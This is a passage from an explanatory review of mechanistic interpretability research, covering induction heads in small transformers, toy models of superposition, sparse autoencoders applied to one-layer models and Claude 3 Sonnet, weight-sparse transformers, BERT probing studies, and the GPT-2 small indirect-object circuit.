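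But the account is incomplete even when the tables are small, because a one-layer model can do things that no collection of skip-trigrams can. The weights of a head add up to one, so when it attends more to one token, it attends less to the others. For example, suppose each text consists of X or Y, then 1 or 2, then a question mark, and the correct next token is "yes" after X1 and Y2 but "no" after X2 and Y1. Skip-trigrams give each earlier token a fixed number of points in favour of "yes", and the points add up. The totals for X1 and Y2 must therefore have the same sum as the totals for X2 and Y1, because the same four tokens are involved. This makes it impossible for X1 and Y2 to both have positive totals while X2 and Y1 both have negative ones, as the correct answers require.

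Two attention heads can solve the problem. The first attends to Y if Y is present, and copies nothing from it. If Y is absent, it attends to the digit and raises "yes" for 1 and "no" for 2. The second head does the same with X in place of Y, but raises "no" for 1 and "yes" for 2. A researcher who read only the skip-trigrams from these heads' tables would miss that another token can suppress their effect. Elhage and colleagues mention in passing that attention depends on all the available tokens, but their description of one-layer models as a combination of word pairs and skip-trigrams is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the text and on what each model has learned.

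### Two layers: heads that build on other heads

A second attention layer is useful because its heads read a residual stream that the first layer has already written to; more skip-trigrams alone would add little. A later head can use an earlier head's output in its query, key or value, and "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls these Q-, K- and V-composition.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. If one head moves information from position 1 to position 2 and another moves it from position 2 to position 3, the pair acts as a "virtual" head that moves it from position 1 to position 3. Two layers with 12 heads each contain 144 possible pairs, and the number grows quickly in deeper models.

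*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* tested whether these virtual heads matter in its two-layer model. The test recorded the attention weights, then ran the model again with those weights fixed and every head's output removed from the residual stream, leaving only the direct path. Each further run put back the head outputs saved from the run before, which allowed paths through one more head. The improvement from one run to the next shows how much the longer paths contribute. Virtual heads contributed little, and the individual heads of the second layer mattered most. The test does not measure the effects of Q- and K-composition, because the attention weights stayed fixed throughout.

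### How an induction head works

K-composition turned out to be the important kind of composition. In small two-layer models, its main use is to build induction heads, which Olah had discovered. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

A model reads the sequence A B C A, preceded by a special marker for the start of the text, and has to predict what follows the second A. B is a good guess because it followed the first A, and the model needs two attention heads to make that guess.

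The first head is in the first layer and always attends mainly to the previous position. At position 2, where the token is B, it reads the embedding of A from position 1 and writes a transformed copy into the residual stream. The stream at position 2 now contains the embedding of B and, in different directions, the information that the previous token was A. The same head writes information about B at position 3 and about C at position 4.

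The second head, the induction head, is in the second layer. At position 4, it computes its query from the current token, A. It computes its keys from the directions the first head wrote to, so each position's key reflects the token before it. The query therefore matches the key at position 2. The induction head attends there, reads the embedding of B and raises B's logit.

| Position | Token | What the first head writes there | Match with the query from position 4 |
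|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | the start marker | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

If the current token has not appeared before, no key matches. The induction head then attends to the start marker and has almost no effect.

In terms of path expansion, the attention score of the second head contains a term of the form

(W_E tᵢ)ᵀ W_QK W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ W_E tⱼ₋₁

where W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ belongs to the head that attends to the previous token. This term compares the current token with the token just before position j. If the matrices in the middle give high scores to identical tokens, the result is an induction head.

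One layer is not enough for this. A single head at position 4 could match the current A with the A at position 1, but it would then copy information from position 1, which contains nothing about B. Position 2 holds B, but it contains no information about the preceding A until another head supplies it. A one-layer model can still copy B if B is the kind of token that often follows A. An induction head doesn't need such statistics, because it uses what happened earlier in the same text.

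The researchers' design choices for these models also limited which mechanisms could form. Many transformers add information about position to the residual stream. In such a model, a first-layer head at the second A could copy the position of the first A, and a second-layer head could then use it in its query to attend one place further on. The models in the paper supply position only when a head computes its queries and keys, so no head can copy it to another place. *Induction heads*, an illustrated explanation of both versions, points out that this rules out the version based on Q-composition unless the model recomputes the positions, and reports no evidence that this happens.

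### Testing the account

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* illustrates the behaviour of induction heads with the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where names such as "Dursley" span several tokens and recur. Because one familiar paragraph is weak evidence, the paper also tests the heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help predict such text, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current one.

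Like the drawn curves that researchers had shown to InceptionV1's curve detectors, this test uses artificial inputs that contain the supposed pattern and little else. It is good evidence that the heads can carry out induction in general and have not simply memorised common phrases, but it cannot show that induction is all they do on ordinary text.

A second test used the weights. If the account is right, an induction head must copy the token it attends to, and the term in its attention score that depends on the first head must favour identical tokens. The matrices for these two behaviours should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, and in every induction head the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this test was circular, because they had picked out these heads by the strength of their K-composition. They answered that strong composition could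 just as well have had negative eigenvalues, which seems right. However, the paper has no equivalent of the hand-written curve detectors, the most demanding test in the InceptionV1 work.

### The composition that a bug had hidden

In the original paper, a diagram of the connections between heads in the two-layer model showed only one significant kind of composition, K-composition, and only one first-layer head that took part in it, the one that attends to the previous token. The other heads appeared to work alone.

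Part of this tidiness came from a programming error. Composition was measured by multiplying the matrices of two heads and computing the size of the product with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Because the matrices were very large, the calculations used a library written to speed them up. For some quantities, such as eigenvalues, changing the order from AB to BA gives the same answer and can save a great deal of time. The library used a similar shortcut for the Frobenius norm, where it isn't valid.

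The faulty calculation happened to measure something close to what the researchers were looking for. It showed how much an induction head builds its query from the directions into which the previous-token head moves information. Induction heads should do exactly that, so the diagram highlighted them and filtered out most other composition.

Olah described the error in a correction that the authors added to the paper. The K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as the paper reported, but the model contains more composition than that. In particular, two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The authors had already described more complicated induction heads like these in other models, so the correction fits their general theory, but it counts against their description of this model as having one simple connection and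 little else. They missed a mistake about which heads compose even in a two-layer model, partly because the wrong description agreed with the theory.

### Are heads easier to read than neurons?

Nanda told AXRP that researchers were "just much better" at understanding attention heads than neurons, partly because they can look directly at where a head attends. But he warned that this is misleading in several ways. By a late layer, the residual stream at a position may contain mostly information from other positions, so a head that attends to the word "cat" may not be using any information about cats. And because attention weights must sum to one, an otherwise inactive head often attends to the first token. Someone who looked only at the second head in the induction example would also miss the first head, which the second needs in order to attend to the right place.

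Later research casts some doubt on the head as the unit of study. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 small, an openly available language model, and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles, much like the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit* reports an experiment on transformers trained to predict artificial sequences that depend on several independent hidden factors. The models kept the factors separate in the residual stream but did not need separate heads for each factor, because only the combined output of the heads matters. A head that makes no sense alone may therefore be part of a computation that several heads share.

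Adding layers also makes a transformer harder to study. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* traces how a small model predicts the names of a function's arguments in the function's docstring. The circuit involves three levels of composition and one head that does different things in different parts of the text. It recovers at most half of the model's performance on the task, even though this model has no MLP layers either.

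### What it cost to leave out the MLP layers

MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. The paper's methods explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads in a full model read from MLP layers or write to them. Elhage and colleagues called the omission of MLP layers a major weakness. They expected their methods to work on the parts of large models where heads interact mainly with one another, and they reported that induction heads also form in large models.

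Path expansion can't continue through an MLP layer because the layer's neurons apply GELU, a smoothed version of the rule that sets negative values to zero, and nobody can multiply out brackets through that function. For these layers, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" recommended returning to the approach of the Circuits thread and finding out what each neuron represents, how the model computes it and how later parts use it.

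Some of the new mathematics would still help. In a one-layer transformer, researchers can calculate how strongly each token excites or inhibits a neuron, both directly and when a given head attends to that token. This is a little like the grids of weights in InceptionV1, with heads in place of relative positions. A head that always attends to the previous token is equivalent to one cell of a grid, while another head might attend to the previous verb, wherever it is. The curve detectors had been much easier to understand because their weights were organised in grids rather than presented as 25 separate numbers, and researchers hoped to organise a transformer's weights by head in a similar way.

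All this depends on neurons that researchers can interpret. Researchers had some theoretical reasons to expect them. GELU acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage features to line up with neurons, and an MLP layer has more dimensions than the residual stream. In practice, they found it hard even to form hypotheses about most neurons. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. They suspected that superposition made the other neurons hard to interpret.

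## What can toy models and one-layer models show about larger networks?

To check whether superposition caused the unreadable neurons, Anthropic's researchers would have needed a list of the features a model represents, but nobody had one for any real network. So in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generated artificial data from features they had chosen, trained very small networks on it, and looked at how each network stored those features.

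### Storing more features than dimensions

Each input is a list of n numbers, and each number gives the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers, then tries to recover the originals:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the usual name for the rule that sets negative values to zero. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i in the smaller space. To read feature i back, the network measures how strongly h points along Wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

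L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance stands for how much a feature helps with the task. A floppy ear would have high importance for a classifier that tells dog breeds apart.

Without the ReLU, the network represents the m most important features in perpendicular directions and ignores the rest. It could represent more, but features whose directions aren't perpendicular interfere, so activating one also slightly changes the output for the other. In a linear network, this interference always increases the loss by more than representing the extra feature reduces it. The ReLU can make extra features worthwhile by removing some of the interference. If only one feature is active and it makes the output for another negative, the ReLU sets that output to zero, which removes the error completely. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive errors too.

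How many features a network stores in a given number of dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them. When all the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

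### A worked example: the pentagon

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Suppose five equally important features have directions 72 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 1.447, and every bias is −0.447. These two numbers follow from requiring that a feature active at full strength give a reading of 1 and its nearest neighbours a reading of 0. That feature contributes to every other feature's reading. The contribution is 1.447 times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0.447 at 72 degrees and −1.171 at 144 degrees.

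| Feature | Direction | Sum before the ReLU, feature 1 active | Reading | Sum before the ReLU, features 1 and 3 active | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.000 | 1 | −0.171 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.000 | 0 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| 3 | 144° | −1.618 | 0 | −0.171 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −1.618 | 0 | −1.171 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.000 | 0 | −1.171 | 0 |

With one active feature, the network recovers the input exactly. When features 1 and 3 are both active, each pushes the other's value below zero, so the network outputs zero for both. It outputs a positive value for feature 2, which is absent, because feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.447 from each, while the bias cancels only one of the two contributions. When two neighbouring features are active, the network outputs positive values for only those two, but each value is 1.447 instead of 1.

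The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active at the same time. In the paper's pentagon experiment, each feature was active 5% of the time. At that rate, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature, and about 2% contain two or more. If each feature were active half the time, about 81% of inputs would contain two or more, and the pentagon would be wrong most of the time.

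These numbers are idealised, because recovery is exact only at full strength. A feature at half strength would be recovered as 0.28, and one below about 0.31 as zero. The networks in the experiment had to handle the whole range from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues report that, for this reason, their pentagons had directions longer than 1 and slightly negative biases.

### Which results might carry over

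The toy networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. In the simplest test, a network with one dimension for two features could either keep only one or store both in opposite directions, which failed only when both were active and cancelled out. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance and found sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The boundaries roughly matched a separate calculation of which option had the lowest error. This gave them some hope, because it suggests that superposition might disappear entirely under the right conditions.

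Larger toy networks, with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, produced more shapes. To find them, the researchers calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, a feature in an opposite pair 1/2, and a feature in a pentagon 2/5. The scores clustered at fractions like these, which correspond to pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and a few other shapes.

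The researchers thought this looked "too elegant to be true", and there are good reasons to doubt that real networks look like it. The features were all equally important, equally sparse and independent of one another. When the researchers made one feature of the pentagon steadily sparser, the pentagon stretched and then collapsed into two opposite pairs, leaving that feature out. To get clean shapes, they also had to train each two-dimensional network several times and keep the best result, whereas a company normally trains a large language model once.

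The results for related features seem more useful. Toy networks placed features that often occur together at right angles if there was room, and made features that rarely occur together share dimensions. InceptionV1 did something similar by spreading its car feature over neurons that detect dogs.

Neurons in a real network also compute with features, rather than only storing them. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Two neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features this way. When features were dense, each neuron handled a single feature. As features became sparser, a few neurons began to handle several, and at the highest sparsity all of them did.

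In between, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron seems to respond to a single feature if researchers examine only its strongest activations, but its weaker activations show the others. Researchers had already seen this in language models. The toy results also fit the observation that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, since those layers detect features such as floppy ears, which are rarer than the edges detected in early layers. Both observations predate the toy models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

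Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the basic experiments. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood also reported that the boundaries between the phases look quite different with other activation functions. So the general finding that sparse features lead to superposition is fairly secure for small networks, but the details depend on design choices that a language model may not share.

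### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can also respond to several features even when the network has enough dimensions for all of them. A network might store as many features as it has dimensions, in perpendicular directions that do not line up with individual neurons. Every neuron would then respond to every feature, but a later layer could still separate the features perfectly. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a code is fully distributed without any superposition. The activation function makes this less likely in MLP layers but does not rule it out.

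In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found another reason for polysemantic neurons in how language models are trained. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, even though no two features are ever active together and nothing is in superposition.

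The example depends on cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, which rewards a network for narrowing down the possibilities. The toy models used squared error. With that loss, a network may do equally well with neurons that each have one meaning. Bricken and colleagues saw the effect in practice when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint makes superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

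This result changed the direction of Anthropic's work. Elhage and colleagues had proposed building networks without superposition, finding the feature directions in an ordinary network after training, or combining the two approaches. After attempts at the first approach failed, Bricken's team turned to the second.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. Its purpose is to rewrite each vector of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. It does so in two steps:

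fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

x ≈ b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

The encoder first calculates how active each dictionary feature is. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared difference between x and this sum, plus a penalty proportional to the total of the activations. The penalty makes the autoencoder reconstruct each vector from few features. The directions all have length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

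The autoencoder's encoder has the same form as the second half of the toy network, which uses a matrix, a bias and a ReLU to recover features from a space with fewer dimensions than features. The researchers supplied the features in the toy experiment, but the autoencoder has to find them from the activations alone, which is possible only if few are active at once. Stronger algorithms exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the language model itself can't access.

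*Towards Monosemanticity* applies sparse autoencoders to what it calls "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". The model has one attention layer and one MLP layer with 512 neurons, so it is essentially one of the earlier attention-only models with an MLP layer added. The autoencoders were trained on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and the paper examines one with 4,096 features most closely.

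One of those features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, as the toy models would suggest, because text is rarely in two languages at once. When the researchers held the feature at its maximum value, the model's output changed to Arabic script.

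They had chosen that feature because it is easy to test. To judge typical features, Adam Jermyn, one of the team, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn sampled examples evenly from weak to strong activations, to avoid being misled by the strongest ones. The median score was 12 for features, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 for neurons, meaning that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. Anthropic's language model Claude also wrote explanations of the features and neurons and used them to guess which tokens each one makes more likely. Its guesses were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance would give 50%.

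An autoencoder will produce a dictionary of features from any data, so interpretable features might only reflect patterns in the text. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the language model's weights and training a new autoencoder on the shuffled model. Most of the new features responded to single tokens or to collections of contexts that made little sense. The richer features found in the original model therefore depend on what it has learned.

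The team could not say how complete the dictionary was. Replacing the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. But the larger dictionaries also contain many narrow features (one dictionary has over a hundred for the word "the" in different contexts), and the part still missing may consist of a very long list of rarer ones. The results also might not hold in other models, because features in a one-layer model affect the output almost linearly, which makes them easier to check and perhaps more likely to be directions.

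### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Eight months later, the same company, Anthropic, applied the method to a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model at the time. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many parameters the model has.

| | One-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet |
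|---|---|---|
| Where the activations came from | MLP layer, 512 neurons | residual stream, middle layer |
| Dictionary sizes | 512 to 131,072 | about 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Main judges of interpretability | one blinded person, Claude | Claude 3 Opus, with some manual checks |
| How much the autoencoder captured | 79% to 94.5% of the layer's effect on the loss | at least 65% of the variance in activations |

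The features were much more abstract than those of the small model. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Another responds to errors in computer code. It fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

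Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, to rate from 0 to 3 how well text that activated a feature matched the proposed description. For four features chosen as straightforward, the strong activations matched very well and the weak ones less so. A random sample of 100 features again did better than a random sample of 100 neurons. It is harder to show that a feature fires whenever its concept appears, and the paper's evidence for this is little more than a check that the bridge feature responds to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages.

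The researchers also tested the features by changing how active they were. When they set the code-error feature to a high value, Sonnet invented an error message for correct code. When they set it to a strongly negative value, Sonnet gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Setting the bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum made Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. These experiments show that the directions affect behaviour in the expected way, but results from values that far outside the normal range are weaker evidence of what the features do in ordinary use.

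The method worked on a large model as well as on a one-layer model, which supported the idea behind it, that models store many sparse features as directions. The regular geometry of the toy models didn't carry over, and the paper reports no pentagons in Sonnet. Directions with related meanings do lie close together there. For example, the bridge feature is near features for other places in San Francisco.

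No one got a complete list of features either. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did. The team calls its set incomplete and says it lacks rigorous ways to test whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. Elhage and colleagues had wanted a full list so that researchers could rule out certain kinds of harmful behaviour, which they can't do with a partial list.

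### New tests of the toy predictions

Superposition also affects the weights between features, which researchers need to trace circuits. Because features share dimensions, two unrelated features will usually still have some weight between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections interference weights. They came to see these weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model in general, rather than its behaviour on one example at a time. To study the problem, they returned to toy models three years after the first ones.

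In 2026, other researchers questioned whether trained toy networks compute in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises the dispute, which concerns a network of width 50 that must apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Bhagat and colleagues argued that the standard version, trained on squared error, mostly exploits a term that mixes the features and does little computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained the network on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, and obtained a solution that does compute in superposition.

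Networks can therefore learn different mechanisms for the same task depending on the loss. This is the second case, after the on-off neuron, in which the choice of loss changes the conclusion. It matters for language models because they are trained on neither of these losses.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also looked for signs of superposition in large language models. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, they disturbed the models' activations and found evidence that the models correct errors in specific features. A network that stores features in superposition needs some such correction, and the negative bias in the pentagon is a simple form of it. This is among the more direct tests of the theory in real models, but the evidence is still indirect because a network could suppress small disturbances for other reasons.

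### Networks trained to be readable

With weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI returned to building networks that are easier to read from the start, an approach Anthropic's team had given up. They mainly limited the connections, whereas Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had limited how many neurons could be active. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places.

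The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it while everything else was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit and kept the rest of the network, the model did much worse on the task.

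One circuit closes a string with the matching quotation mark, and all nine of its connections can be traced. Early in the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where that signal determines the closing mark.

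Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of transfer than most of the toy results, because the researchers derived a new prediction from a readable network and confirmed it in ordinary ones.

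Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use, and the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The three circuits they explained by hand took about a day each and were ones that looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things, much as one would expect from Bricken's argument.

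*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in two sparse models, one from OpenAI and one trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of Pythia-70m, a small dense language model used for comparison.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps called bridges to translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect.

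The team suggests building a series of sparse models, up to about GPT-3's ability, to serve as model organisms for larger systems. This assumes that sparse and dense transformers learn the same kinds of circuits. So far, the bracket error and the bridges support that assumption only for small models of Python code.

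## Which language models took InceptionV1's place?

Researchers have divided their attention among several language models, so no single one took InceptionV1's place. They have usually picked a model because someone had already made it easier to study, for example by releasing its weights or training a dictionary of its features.

### BERT and its 150 studies

BERT, which Google released in 2018, was the first language model with a large research literature on its internals. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed more than 150 studies of it. BERT is a transformer, but it reads the text on both sides of a word and is trained mainly to fill in hidden words rather than to predict the next one. Users then train it further for a particular job, such as answering questions.

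Researchers chose BERT because it was popular and worked well. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) notes that BERT-based models led two major benchmarks, although nobody could explain why they did so well. Rogers and colleagues add that the size of transformers made it hard to retrain them with parts changed or removed, so many researchers examined the finished model instead.

Far more people published on BERT than took part in the Circuits thread, but most of them started from linguistics. In a typical study, researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations. Probes could recover parts of speech and much of a sentence's structure. Other researchers looked for attention heads with a grammatical role, and found one that matched expressions referring to the same thing about as well as a rule-based system.

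A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In one study from the review, Ettinger found that BERT's predictions did not change when she shuffled the words of a sentence or removed its subject and object. Rogers and colleagues thought that BERT probably has some knowledge of syntax but doesn't need it for its tasks. They also warned that different probing methods can give contradictory results. The studies therefore identified many things that BERT encodes, but showed much less about how it computes anything.

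Anthropic's researchers did not build on this work when they turned to language. Their small transformers predicted the next token, as GPT-3 does. Researchers who wanted to study a real model of that kind needed one with public weights, such as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019.

### Why GPT-2 small?

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and is easily small enough to load on a laptop. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, told the podcast Latent Space in *The Utility of Interpretability* that newcomers can do this research without much computing power, because they can load some open models on a laptop.

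Researchers also built tools for GPT-2 early. In 2020 a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream partway through GPT-2 by the unembedding matrix, a step that normally happens only after the last layer. The result shows which next tokens score highest at that stage. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the logit lens as the first technique of its type. Later, Neel Nanda started TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets a researcher read or overwrite any activation in GPT-2 and similar models with a few lines of code.

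### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small. They wanted to explain how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Choosing whichever of the two names appears only once is enough to get the right answer.

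The team generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The two logits differed by 3.56 on average, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching. This method runs a model on one text and saves its activations, then runs it on a second text and overwrites one activation with the saved value. If the output changes, that activation carried information the model uses. They saved activations from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". A head's output from this sentence contains nothing about Mary or John, or about which name occurs twice. If copying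 it into the original run makes the logit difference fall sharply, the head matters.

The team developed path patching because ordinary patching does not show whether a head affects the answer directly or through later heads. Path patching overwrites a head's output only where it reaches a chosen destination, such as the final logits or the queries of one later head. The team worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that affect the answer directly and then for heads that affect those. The method resembles path expansion, which traces routes through an attention-only model by algebra, but it relies on experiment and so also works in a model with MLP layers.

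The search found 26 heads, which the researchers sorted into seven classes. In the example sentence, they work in roughly this order:

| Class | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | record that the token before "went" was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | write the position of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | write the same position signal |
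| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | final "to" | varies | do the name movers' work if those are missing |

The three name movers copy almost any name. When the researchers passed names through these heads' output-value matrices, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The choice between Mary and John therefore depends on where the name movers attend, which four S-inhibition heads control. When the researchers patched those four heads, the name movers attended more to "John".

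The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a name's position rather than the name itself. When the researchers gave the model outputs from the duplicate-token and induction heads that pointed to the wrong position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8% as large. Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads as predicting the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, so it was surprising that in this circuit they help signal that a name has been repeated.

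When the team disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these backup heads and suspected that they form because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Because of such backups, researchers who remove one part at a time could easily conclude that an important part does nothing.

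### How complete is the explanation?

The researchers tested their circuit in three ways, each time disabling heads by replacing their outputs with an average over the three-name sentences. They didn't set the outputs to zero because later layers may depend on the usual level of a head's output.

To test faithfulness, they disabled every head outside the circuit, and the remaining heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This is a good result, but passing this test isn't enough. If a model had two identical circuits for a task, either one would pass alone, and an explanation that mentioned only one would leave out half of the mechanism.

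To test whether the circuit was complete, the team removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and compared how the two behaved. The two behaved similarly when the team removed heads at random or one class at a time. But a search for the heads that would make the gap between them largest found sets for which it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the account is still missing some of the mechanism. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not interpret them.

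To test minimality, the researchers checked that every head in the circuit matters. For each head, they found a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing the head itself changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model on the faithfulness test, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. But it did worse when the team removed heads at random. A researcher who tested only faithfulness would have had no reason to look for the other heads.

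Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. The circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so they predicted that repeating both names would cause errors. They wrote that John and Mary went to the store, added "Mary had a good day", and then began a sentence in which John gives someone a bottle of milk. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

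The MLP layers are the largest gap. The researchers left them running in all the main experiments, so the 87% includes whatever they contribute. When the researchers disabled every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### One behaviour instead of one region

Wang and colleagues compared their work to the study of model organisms in biology, a comparison Olah's group might also have made. But they divided up their network differently. *Curve Detectors* studied what ten neighbouring neurons do on any photograph, while *Interpretability in the Wild* looked for the parts of the whole network that handle one kind of sentence. It covers attention heads from almost every layer, but only on text from 15 templates.

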